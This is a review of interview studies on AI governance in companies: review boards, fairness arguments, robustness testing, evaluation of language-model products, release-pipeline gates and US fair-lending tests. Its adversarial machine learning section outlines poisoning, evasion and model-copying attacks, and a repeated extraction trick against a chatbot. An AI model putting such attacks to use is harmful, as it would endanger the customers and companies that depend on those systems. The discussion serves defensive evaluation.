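| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, with more scrutiny for higher risks | Yes, approval needs consensus |

All eight organisations have a board that reviews their algorithms, but only five of the boards can refuse a model, and the boards differ sharply on the four questions about a gate. The clinicians' board has no firm trigger, so a team that expects trouble can avoid review by not asking for it. The second health board can refuse a model, but it reviews documentation, so its evidence is only as good as what the developers wrote down. Its voting rule could also let one doubtful member block a launch, if approval must be unanimous, or let one keen member allow it, if refusal must be unanimous.

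Some reviews are nearly a formality, while others cause long delays. A participant in finance said low-risk models might get approval almost at once and complex ones in two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, a tool used alongside electronic health records could take more than a year to pass review, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Some boards send a model back for improvement or approve it with conditions, so they can change a launch without refusing it.

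Five of the boards relied on volunteers, and one participant said the volunteers struggled to review models on time because their main jobs came first. The third health board and both finance boards made membership part of certain jobs. Four participants described an individual with the power to approve algorithms, and three of these participants were in organisations that also had a board. One person can decide faster, but participants worried about conflicts of interest and what happens when that person leaves.

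Nearly all the interviewees struggled to say what success would look like for a board. Boards counted approvals, registered tools or overdue findings, and one finance board took a lack of public failures as a good sign. The first health board counted problems caught before deployment, and the third health board recorded the outcomes of its reviews. Those figures could show whether boards that can refuse a launch ever do so, and whether they change what an organisation launches, but Hadley and colleagues don't report them.

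All the participants in the health sector and the finance industry had a board. This fits the factor that interviewees most often linked to success, which was building AI review into checks that the organisation already had. Ten of the 17 wanted this. The fairness questions on the privacy form were also added to an existing check. The study can't show how common such boards are in either sector, because it covered so few organisations and its participants were chosen as people likely to be active in this work.

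### Do business arguments narrow the work?

Most of these tactics present fairness as good for the business. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offered instead to help them make a better product. Nearly all the participants in Wang and colleagues' study reframed their work as useful to the company.

The practical defence of this approach is that it brings in money and staff that moral arguments often don't. It can also correct product teams' common fear that fairness work will make their models less accurate. Dave found that in practice it did not.

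The objection is that the company will then support only the work that pays. Ali and colleagues draw on research by Metcalf, Moss and boyd, who named faith in markets as one of the beliefs in technology companies that conflict with ethics work. Wang and colleagues partly agree, and accept that the strategies they collected may be "more of a patch than a treatment". In one of their own examples, a participant persuaded a team to make its product more explainable and transparent by arguing that people would then share more data. Users may have got better explanations, but the team's reason for giving them was to collect more data.

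A small change in profit can decide whether the invented bank's lending business supports a fairness improvement. To raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.80, the bank must approve 30 more people in group B. The ratio rises by the same amount however many of them repay. Suppose the bank earns $200 on each loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on each default. If two of the 30 default, it gains $1,600, and the lending business will probably welcome the change. If four default, it loses $2,800, and the business case is against the change.

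The critics are therefore right about how to set a pass mark, since a mark that depends on profit protects people only when protecting them is cheap. They are less convincing about how to get a check started, because the data scientist whose checklists were rejected won a place in the launch process with a practical argument. Staff can use the business case to get a check triggered and funded, but they need another basis for deciding what counts as failure.

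A budget won this way is also easy to lose. Three participants in Wang and colleagues' study described hiring pauses in 2023, and five said they had more resources when the economy was good. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired, because employers judged them on code or efficiency and didn't measure the failures they prevented. Cuts at one company could help staff elsewhere. Seven participants in Wang and colleagues' study mentioned rivals that had mistreated or dropped their responsible AI teams, which gave the participants' employers a chance to stand out.

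These interviews all date from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show whether such teams have grown or shrunk since. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues studied daily practice rather than team size in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025). They interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, about half of them in general software development, and concluded that companies still weren't doing enough to apply ethical guidelines in everyday engineering.

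## Interviews on robustness testing and on evaluating language-model products

Data scientists have to measure a model's accuracy to train it, so almost every team has an accuracy test well before launch. A robustness check is extra work that someone has to ask for. In interview studies up to 2023, very few interviewees had tested whether an attacker could manipulate their models.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks. An attacker could poison the invented bank's model by slipping false repayment records into the training data, or evade it by adjusting an application until the model approves it. A rival could copy the model by sending it thousands of made-up applications and recording the scores.

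### Accuracy first, attacks last

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools (the paper's introduction gives 25 of 28). One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about targeted phishing emails and malware.

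These organisations knew how to make security part of a release. All were familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks that grew out of Microsoft's two-month halt to new software in 2002 to fix known security bugs. But those checks look for flaws in code, and a model can be poisoned even when its code has none. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning libraries had already been tested against attacks. Ten of the organisations used models that another company hosted, and one respondent expected the provider to make them robust. Most of the 28 organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and banking, so less security-conscious organisations were probably no better prepared.

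Three years later, Mink, Kaur and colleagues asked 21 data scientists and engineers what stopped them from defending their models (*Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, 2023). The researchers recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

All 21 participants measured performance automatically, because they could not build a model without doing so. Some also tried odd inputs, such as negative numbers or complex sentences, and one told colleagues "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". Another participant's team compared current data with the previous month's to check for shifts. Only one participant tested a model for attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards. Odd inputs and shifting data cause visible errors in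 ordinary use, whereas a successful attack may affect only the attacker's own cases and leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

Freelancers may not know everything a client's security staff do, so these interviews could understate the testing. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 study of 15 interviews, gives another reason for caution. Defences came up in 13 of the interviews. All 13 included ordinary measures such as passwords and encryption, and eight included a defence specific to machine learning. Interviewees had often built the specific defences into their systems without thinking of them as security, so a company can have some protection against manipulation that its staff wouldn't mention if asked about attacks.

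### Why attacks had low priority

Many practitioners had never seen an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 of them (17.3%) reported that someone or something had got around their AI system. The researchers classed only five of these incidents (3.6% of the sample) as attacks on the model. Two of the five involved self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another, supply-chain workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation. The other 19 reports described data breaches or ordinary security incidents, or were too vague to classify.

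When participants dismissed a type of attack, they usually said that outsiders couldn't reach the data, that the attack didn't apply to their product or that nobody would gain from it. These can be good reasons. One participant's organisation trained its models on clinical studies it had run itself, which an outsider would find hard to poison. But an attacker can often find an input that fools a model without breaking in, just by trying inputs and watching the results. Mink and colleagues interviewed someone whose company let clients send inputs to its models and receive the results, yet he thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

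Even staff who took the threat seriously had trouble acting on it. Security and machine learning teams rarely worked together, and often neither was clearly responsible for protecting the model. Projects were short, specialists were expensive, and some defences make a model less accurate. If a defence lowers the invented bank's accuracy from 86% to 84%, the bank will make 20 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. It will notice those mistakes, but it may never face the attack that the defence protects against. One of Mink and colleagues' participants thought that a bank would refuse to trade accuracy for protection and that the security staff would have to adapt.

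The low priority may have been reasonable. Five incidents among 139 people don't suggest that attacks were common, and an ordinary data breach may well have been the greater danger. But companies that don't monitor for attacks will miss some of them, and the damage can be serious. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who fooled facial recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate its customers. The sensible response is to test only the models that outsiders can reach and profit from fooling.

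Companies adopted protective measures in response to experience. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more of these measures if they had already suffered an incident, expected one or had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. Fairness testing began similarly, in response to complaints.

More recent evidence from practitioners is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. That fits the earlier interviews, but the survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. It can't show whether companies now test for attacks more often.

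### Products built on bought language models

A company that buys access to a large language model, which generates text in response to text, has no training data from which to set aside test cases, so it lacks even the accuracy test that comes with training. The team has to write its own questions and decide what counts as a good answer. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a summary or a sympathetic reply to a complaint is good.

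van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who worked on such products. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five staff to some with more than 500, and the products included a medical transcription system, a legal research tool and voice controls for cars. The interviews took place between February and May 2025. The researchers identified ten practices:

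| Practice | People who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Turning vague goals into things to test | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to test | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Making one-off tests reusable | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
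| Recording and sharing methods | 6 |

In a vibe check, someone tries out the product and judges the results by feel. This can be quite methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like that character, and scored the replies out of ten in a huge spreadsheet.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to language models, and that researchers should help teams do them well instead of trying to replace them. This is convincing for finding problems, because a person can notice a patronising tone that no one had thought to measure. It is less convincing for deciding whether to launch, because the person judging often built the product and nobody else can check the standard they used. One data scientist avoided this problem by using vibe checks only to learn what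 to look for, then generating a structured set of answers for users to rate.

### Results that nobody acts on

Seventeen of the 19 participants described what the researchers call the results-actionability gap, in which a team has evaluation results but doesn't know how to turn them into improvements. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to act on without knowing its cause. The fault may lie in the model, the instructions the company gives it, the search system that fetches documents for it, or a combination of these. User comments can be just as hard to act on. When a young woman called one chatbot patronising, the team believed her but couldn't tell which part of the system to change.

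The gap explains why problems stay unfixed better than it explains why products launch with them. A company can hold back a bad chatbot without knowing why it is bad. One participant's team measured "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents supported the answers, mainly because colleagues objected to that measure least. When she asked what the company would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that it would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether it would pull the product. The company had no rule for blocking a launch based on the score, and a better diagnosis wouldn't have given it one. Another participant described how teams respond to problems found late: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

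Van der Maden and colleagues suggest, based largely on what worked for their participants, that teams plan the evaluation while they design the product, record what they learn about failures, and change one thing at a time. One participant's team began by listing what must not happen, turned the list into requirements and tied each test to a requirement, so that a failed test pointed to what had gone wrong. The same list could also set the conditions for launch, if someone has the authority to enforce them.

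Even teams with more resources find it hard to evaluate language-model products. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses. They identified 19 solutions that teams were trying in order to assure the quality of products that contain language models. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, the Microsoft teams still spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. One engineer reported losing sleep over the uncertainty.

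Both studies mostly describe products that answer, summarise or classify. Many companies now build agents, which carry out a task over many steps, and *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that earlier interview studies of AI-based software predate this shift. Agents are harder to test because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes about two-thirds of 20-step tasks (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

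### A chatbot with a pass mark

A hypothetical retailer builds a support chatbot on a language model it bought. The team writes 200 test questions about deliveries and refunds, and decides to launch if the chatbot answers at least 180 correctly. On Monday it scores 183. On Tuesday, with nothing changed, it scores 178, and over the next three days it scores 181, 176 and 182, so whether it passes depends on the day of the test.

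The scores vary because a language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random from several likely options. Suppose the chatbot always gets 150 of the questions right, always gets ten wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right three times in four. Its average score is then 150 + 30 = 180. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from the average, is:

√(40 × 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 questions

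About 95% of its scores will therefore lie between 175 and 185. It has a 58% chance of passing on any one run, and a team that can repeat a failed test twice has a 93% chance of getting a pass. Two other versions of the chatbot, which differ only in how often they get the 40 uncertain questions right, show what a fixed pass mark does to weaker and stronger products:

| Average score | Passes a single run | Passes at least one of three runs | Ten-run average is at least 180 |
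|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | 12% | 32% | Almost never |
| 180 | 58% | 93% | About half the time |
| 184 | 97% | Over 99% | Almost always |

With three attempts, the weakest version gets through about a third of the time, although its average is below the pass mark. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers naturally rerun a test after a surprising failure, but few do so after a surprising pass.

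The team can fix most of this by deciding in advance to run the test ten times and use the average, which cuts the standard deviation from 2.7 questions to about 0.9. A chatbot whose average is very close to 180 will still pass or fail by luck, so the team could launch at 182 or above, refuse below 178, and have a named person outside the team decide the cases in between.

The retailer could also turn down the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. The scores would vary less, but it would have to launch the chatbot with the same setting, or it would have tested a different product. Steadier answers also aren't necessarily better, because the chatbot may give the same wrong answer every time.

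Running the same questions more times doesn't correct for a poor choice of questions. If the team wrote 200 new questions of the same kind, the chatbot's long-run average score would typically change by about three questions, however many times the team ran each set. Only a larger set would reduce that error. If customers ask about things that none of the questions cover, the score doesn't measure how the chatbot will handle them.

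An average can also hide the most serious errors. Ten wrong answers about delivery times are a nuisance, but one wrong answer telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe could lead to a fire. The team might pick ten critical questions and require a correct answer to every one in all ten runs. Even a chatbot that gets each question right 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance of passing (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the retailer can't accept even one error in 100, it should send those questions to a person or a fixed reply rather than keep adjusting the model.

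Deliberate attacks also need a separate test, because an attacker can keep trying. If a trick for extracting other customers' details works 5% of the time, someone who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The same weakness would barely affect the average score on a 200-question test.

Random variation also complicates van der Maden and colleagues' advice to change one thing at a time. Suppose an engineer rewrites the chatbot's instructions and its score rises from 178 to 181. Even with no change to the chatbot, a second run would score at least three points higher than the first about a quarter of the time. Unless the team averages several runs before and after each change, it may keep changes that had no effect.

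### Checks inside the release pipeline

Many software teams release changes through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that starts when an engineer submits new code. The pipeline builds the program, tests it, and releases it to customers if the tests pass. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues hoped that companies would add tests for attacks on models to these pipelines, alongside the security tools already there.

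The retailer could build its chatbot check into a pipeline like this:

1. An engineer changes the chatbot's instructions, or the team switches to a new version of the bought model.
2. The pipeline runs the 200 questions ten times and saves the scores with a record of exactly which version it tested.
3. A program compares the scores with the launch rule. If they are too low or missing, the release stops.
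4. If the average is between 178 and 182, the pipeline waits for the named person to approve or refuse.

Engineers call a rule that a program can apply in this way policy-as-code. It gives a check a fixed trigger and an automatic consequence, which many of the reviews in earlier sections lacked. The version record also stops a team from testing one chatbot and launching another. But someone still has to choose the pass mark, and an engineer who can edit the rule or skip the step can bypass the gate. The retailer would need to give control of the rule to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. A bank would face the same choice with little outside help, since the 2026 US guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI.

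An automated gate also needs an automated way to mark the answers, often a second language model. Three of van der Maden and colleagues' participants used one. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes research by Bena and co-authors in which a language model's judgements changed when the researchers rearranged equivalent material. A chatbot could therefore fail the gate because of a change in the marker. The retailer can reduce this risk by having people mark a sample of the answers, comparing their marks with the model's, and repeating the comparison whenever the marking model changes.

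The review describes many designs for pipeline gates. Some block a release when the required evidence is missing, some demand more evidence for riskier models, and some include tests for attacks. Most of the 44 studies propose a design or a prototype, and fewer evaluate one in realistic use. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a rather different set. The review is better evidence that engineers know how to build such gates than that companies use them.

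Nirujan and colleagues conclude that most governance work is separate from developers' normal workflows, so staff often do fairness checks and documentation afterwards or not at all. They cite no study for this claim, but two of the studies they reviewed support it indirectly. Zampetti and co-authors analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking models after launch or detecting shifts in data. Developers adopted tools that helped them straight away and resisted those that meant rebuilding their pipelines.

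The other study, *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), examined 85 GitHub projects that had shown some concern for responsible AI. The researchers counted 5,733 places where the code used a responsible AI library, 89.3% of them for privacy and 2.1% for fairness. The projects rarely logged fairness metrics or SHAP values, and a pipeline can't enforce a limit on a result it never receives. All of this code was public, though, and a bank or hospital may run stricter checks in a private pipeline.

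Teams can also stop heeding automated checks that raise too many false alarms. The review cites work by Leest and co-authors on systems that monitor data for shifts after launch. Poorly adjusted systems raised so many alarms, with so little guidance on what to do, that some teams ignored them or switched them off. The retailer's original rule, with one run and a pass mark of 180, would tempt teams to do the same, since it would block an unchanged chatbot 42% of the time.

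## Interviews with lenders whose fairness tests regulators inspect

American lenders, unlike the invented retailer with its chatbot, have to be ready to show government examiners the pass marks they choose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in every part of a credit transaction. Federal regulators have long visited lenders to look for discrimination, whether or not anyone has complained, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain about their employers. Black and colleagues studied consumer finance to learn how fairness checks work under routine inspection.

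Their 35 interviewees were 11 engineers, 10 people from third parties such as vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators, and a few had worked on more than one side. The mix is useful because lenders' staff and regulators can correct each other's accounts. Nobody came from a small lender or a state regulator. The interviews describe lenders' habits from just before federal regulators began to withdraw from this work, so some of what follows may be out of date.

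### From risk rating to fairness test

Once reviewers have rated a model's risk, they check whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and calculate how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. At the invented bank, existing debt would pass easily. An applicant's email provider has no obvious link to repayment and may correlate with age, so it would probably go on the red list. A home postcode has some link to repayment, through local house prices and jobs, but may also correlate with race, so reviewers would want to analyse it further.

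The input review guards against disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It can miss disparate impact, because inputs that each look harmless can together produce a large gap between groups. For the riskiest models, reviewers therefore compare results between groups. Besides the adverse impact ratio, interviewees mentioned marginal effects, which measure the difference in the chance of approval, and the standardised mean difference. The latter is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If group A averages 650, group B averages 626 and the standard deviation is 80, the standardised mean difference is 24 ÷ 80 = 0.3. Reviewers can calculate this measure before anyone has chosen a cut-off.

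One lawyer's institution used a different test. It compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. If 6% of past borrowers in group A and 9% in group B defaulted, a model that predicts the same rates passes. Because the test only compares predictions with the past, a model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 could pass even if another model would work as well with a ratio of 0.90.

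### Guessing race from a name and an address

Most lenders do not know their applicants' race. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because applicants may disclose it. For other loans, many lenders estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with data on where people live. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) indicated in a 2014 white paper that lenders could use the method for fairness tests, and many did.

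Here is how it works for one applicant, in a simplified country with only two racial groups. Of the people who share her surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 0.5 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The lender multiplies each surname share by the matching neighbourhood figure:

Black: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80

White: 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30

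The chance that she is Black is then 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.30), or about 73%. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. When the lender works out approval rates, it can count her as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

Errors in these guesses can hide a gap. Suppose the invented bank's two groups are the same size, and BISG assigns a fifth of each group to the other. If the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the measured approval rate is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48% for group B and 57% for group A. The bank would calculate a ratio of 0.84 and pass the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.75. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the applicants BISG classifies most confidently live in segregated, low-income areas.

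Regulators' acceptance of BISG led more lenders to test for fairness, but it also gave them a reason not to ask borrowers about their race, even though asking would produce better data. BISG also doesn't help with disability, which one interviewee called much harder to collect data on. An engineer said that testing of credit models mostly covered race and sex because lenders thought that was enough for regulators, though the law also protects other characteristics.

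### How much accuracy a lender will give up

If the lender considers the gap shown by the test too large, it usually looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis. The team removes one input, retrains the model, records the accuracy and the gap, then puts the input back and removes the next. A model with 30 inputs yields 30 alternatives. The method suits simple models, but a complex model can often reconstruct the information in the removed input from the remaining ones. One engineer called drop-one analysis an old-school method that no longer works.

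A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of models with different inputs and settings. They then choose the one with the smallest gap among those that lose no more than 1% or 2% of performance. That limit, called the tolerance, can matter more than the search.

Suppose the invented bank's search produces two serious candidates. The bank judges their accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen borrower who repays than to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

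| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | AUC lost | Qualifies at 0% tolerance | Qualifies at 1% | Qualifies at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.780 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – |
| Alternative X | 0.776 | 0.84 | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative Y | 0.768 | 0.90 | 1.5% | No | No | Yes |

If the bank tolerates no loss, it launches the baseline, and the search changes nothing. If it tolerates a 1% loss, it can launch X, and at 2% it can launch either X or Y. If approvals in group A stay at 600 per 1,000 applicants, the baseline approves 450 per 1,000 in group B, X approves 504 and Y approves 540. The bank's choice of tolerance therefore decides whether up to 90 more people in every 1,000 group B applicants get a loan.

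The choice of measure can matter as much as the percentage tolerance. The bank might treat an AUC of 0.5 as worthless and count only the improvement over it. The baseline's improvement is 0.280 and X's is 0.276, which is 1.4% less. A tolerance of 1% would now exclude both alternatives, and 2% would admit only X. The lenders in the study used several measures, including AUC, accuracy and forecast losses in dollars.

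Many interviewees said that their firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy. A vendor had heard modellers call a difference of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another described modellers who used a different accuracy measure and would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 against a baseline of 0.50. A former regulator knew of several companies that allowed no change at all and defended this by citing their profits.

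The case for a strict limit is that a less accurate model leads to more defaults, which hurt borrowers as well as the bank. The official commentary on the Act also gave a strict limit some support. It allowed a lender to keep a practice if its business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. A modeller can read "as well" to mean with no loss of accuracy, though a fair lending lawyer can answer that "reasonably" allows for a small loss.

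The strictest limits are open to a statistical objection, because small differences in AUC can be due to chance. Suppose the bank tested its models on 1,000 loans, of which 140 ended in default. Chance alone would typically move an AUC near 0.78 by about 0.02 from one such sample to the next. The difference between two models tested on the same loans varies less, because their AUCs tend to move together, but a difference of 0.004 could still easily be luck. A lender with a million loans could measure a difference of that size properly, but no lender could justify a dispute over 0.000001.

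Lenders rarely set the tolerance in advance. Staff responsible for model performance usually argued over it with staff responsible for fair lending, and one vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". The problem with settling it after the results are in is that everyone involved knows which tolerance would admit which model, so someone who wants to launch the baseline can argue for a tolerance below 0.5%.

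### The memo and the executive

If the lender wants to launch a model despite its disparate impact, staff often write a business justification memo, mainly for regulators. According to one of the vendors, the memo describes the model, lists its inputs, and reports its performance and test results. It also states whether the team found any viable alternatives and, if the team rejected them, why.

With a tolerance of 1%, the bank would have to explain in this memo why it rejected alternative X, but with a tolerance of zero it could truthfully write that it had found no viable alternative. A lender willing to give up less therefore has less to explain, so an examiner who wants to know whether the search was serious should ask to see the tolerance and the rejected models.

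A lender may also use the memo to defend the gap itself. One engineer gave the example of a lender explaining that Black applicants have lower credit scores on average but also a higher observed default rate. Others defended a model as standard in the industry. Since the law requires only a justification, some of these arguments could succeed in court.

An executive can still overrule the fair lending team, because the law lets the lender weigh legal risk against business cost. One lawyer doubted that anyone expected lenders to make decisions that lose money. Some fair lending staff therefore relied on the same kind of persuasion as responsible AI staff in technology firms, even after decades of regulation. One, for example, asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what they were doing.

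### The wall between builders and testers

Many lenders let only the second line see demographic data, to protect themselves against claims of disparate treatment. If the invented bank's data scientist adjusted the model after studying applicants' race, a rejected white applicant might argue that race had affected the decision, even if the aim was to narrow a gap between groups. Black and colleagues think lenders worry too much about this, and they follow a legal analysis by Pauline Kim in rejecting the view that such use of demographic data is generally unlawful. But lenders can't be sure how a court would rule, and many prefer to be cautious.

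This arrangement makes repairs slower and worse. Suppose the second line tells the invented bank's data scientist only that the model failed. She removes length of credit history, retrains the model and sends it back. Two weeks later she hears that it has failed again, but not whether the gap narrowed, widened or stayed the same. A vendor said the arrangement in effect required two complete modelling teams. One engineer, who had wanted modellers to consider fairness from the start, eventually left the company, partly because the second line was so reluctant to talk to the people who built models.

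Some lenders have begun to give modellers information about bias earlier, but Black and colleagues found that change was slow. At one lender, modellers can use an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race or ethnicity. The lender limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran 150 versions could work out a lot about the hidden data. For example, if a modeller reverses the decision on one applicant and one group's approval rate changes, the modeller learns that the applicant belongs to that group. Other lenders let modellers build their best model, freeze it, and only then test it for disparate impact.

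### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Interviewees said that regulators' exams did more than the threat of discrimination suits from borrowers to make lenders run fairness tests. One lawyer said her team worried more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The team searched for alternatives and recorded the search mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam.

A rejected applicant knows about one decision and would need other people's results to show a pattern, while an examiner can ask for the results of thousands of applications and the tests the lender ran. The examiner also comes back, so a lender that ignores a problem this year may have to explain it again later.

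An invented calculation shows how the chance of a penalty could change an executive's decision. Suppose alternative X would cost the bank $300,000 a year in extra defaults, and a penalty for the baseline's gap would cost $10 million. If the executive puts the chance of a penalty at 1% a year, its expected cost is $100,000 and the baseline looks cheaper. At 5%, the expected cost is $500,000 and X looks cheaper. The fair lending team can make the same case about the model either way, but it persuades the executive only when someone is likely to inspect the model. One lawyer said her company's team used news of other lenders' settlements to argue for higher standards.

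Still, this is what participants believe about their own motives. Black and colleagues had no comparison group of similar lenders without examinations. The closest substitute was a vendor who had not seen regular bias testing in insurance and thought companies there would do it only if required. Insurance differs from lending in many other ways, so this is weak evidence on its own. It is more persuasive alongside a lender's lawyer who said the company would not do the review at all without the legal risk, because that is an unflattering admission.

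Examinations also affect which work lenders neglect. If examiners accept tests for race and sex, a lender gains nothing by testing for other characteristics. A lender will also put its effort into documents if examiners mostly read those.

### Two readings of vague rules

Regulators do not require a specific metric, threshold or tolerance. An engineer with experience as a regulator was not sure they had ever seen two institutions test for fairness in exactly the same way.

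Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods. One trained as many alternative models as its budget allowed and used demographic data only to compare them after training. Its lawyers accepted this because the data never went into a model. An engineer had used a generative adversarial network, a method that trains two models against each other, and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis. If regulators had issued a list of approved techniques ten years earlier, it might not have included either method.

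Other lenders used the same freedom to do very little. The engineer who had been a regulator said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search rather than a better model. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing of ordinary models built on standard credit data, because it expected to justify them as common practice and wasn't sure what it would change. Such a firm can truthfully say that it has a fair lending programme, even though it never tests many of its models.

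The second use was probably more common. Drop-one analysis was the main or only method that many interviewees discussed, and a former regulator said that companies tended to do nothing more. But these are impressions from 35 interviews, and several engineers said that their firms were starting to reconsider old methods.

Lenders took up BISG once the CFPB had described it, which suggests that they would also follow a tolerance set by regulators. But BISG also became a reason not to collect better data, and a required tolerance of 1% might similarly become the most that any lender accepted. The best version would set a minimum tolerance and let lenders choose how to search. That would stop them from ruling out every alternative in advance, without tying them to methods that will soon be out of date. Lenders would probably challenge it in court, because it would make them bear a cost that the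 law has not clearly required.

### Model validation before and after April 2026

Model validation is the other long-established check in banks, and it concerns mainly whether a model works. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them, and have qualified people who had not built them review their design, data and results. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts with enough influence to get a model changed. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2:

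| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with unusual exposure to model risk |
| Which systems | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex quantitative methods, but not generative or agentic AI |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built the model nor use it | Experts with enough independence to be objective, however the bank organises them |
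| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| After a serious failure | No use, or use only under tight limits, until the bank fixes it | The bank considers whether to adjust or rebuild the model |
| Ignoring the guidance | Not addressed | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

The change in the row on serious failure matters most for who can stop a launch. A validator could once point to federal guidance that a badly flawed model should stay out of use. The new text still calls for reviewers with the standing to bring about change, but it lets the bank decide how to act on their findings. It also says that validation generally comes before first use, but it allows exceptions for reasons such as "an urgent business need". An executive who wants a loan model live before the holiday shopping season could probably cite that exception. When a bank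 does use a model before validating it, it should tell users about the model's limits and consider controls, such as restricting its use.

The sentence about supervisory criticism changes less than it seems to, because the Federal Reserve text cites existing regulations on the status of guidance in general. The text also warns that examiners may still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or take unsafe risks. So the invented bank has little to fear from skipping validation if nothing goes wrong, but examiners could still act if it later loses a great deal of money on bad loans.

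The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, however risky the system is. The bank's loan model is ordinary machine learning, so the guidance covers it if the bank is large enough. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that tells customers which loan to apply for. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

A validator's approval is little evidence that a model is fair. Validators can make a fair lending team's job harder, because they focus on performance and may be the ones who object to losing 0.004 of AUC. The OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring dealt with both performance and fairness, and included an appendix on safety and compliance. The OCC withdrew that guidance the day it issued the new guidance.

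### The end of the effects test, and what lenders did next

Regulation B sets out how lenders must apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 it had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in its April 2026 rule and declared that the Act does not provide for it. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

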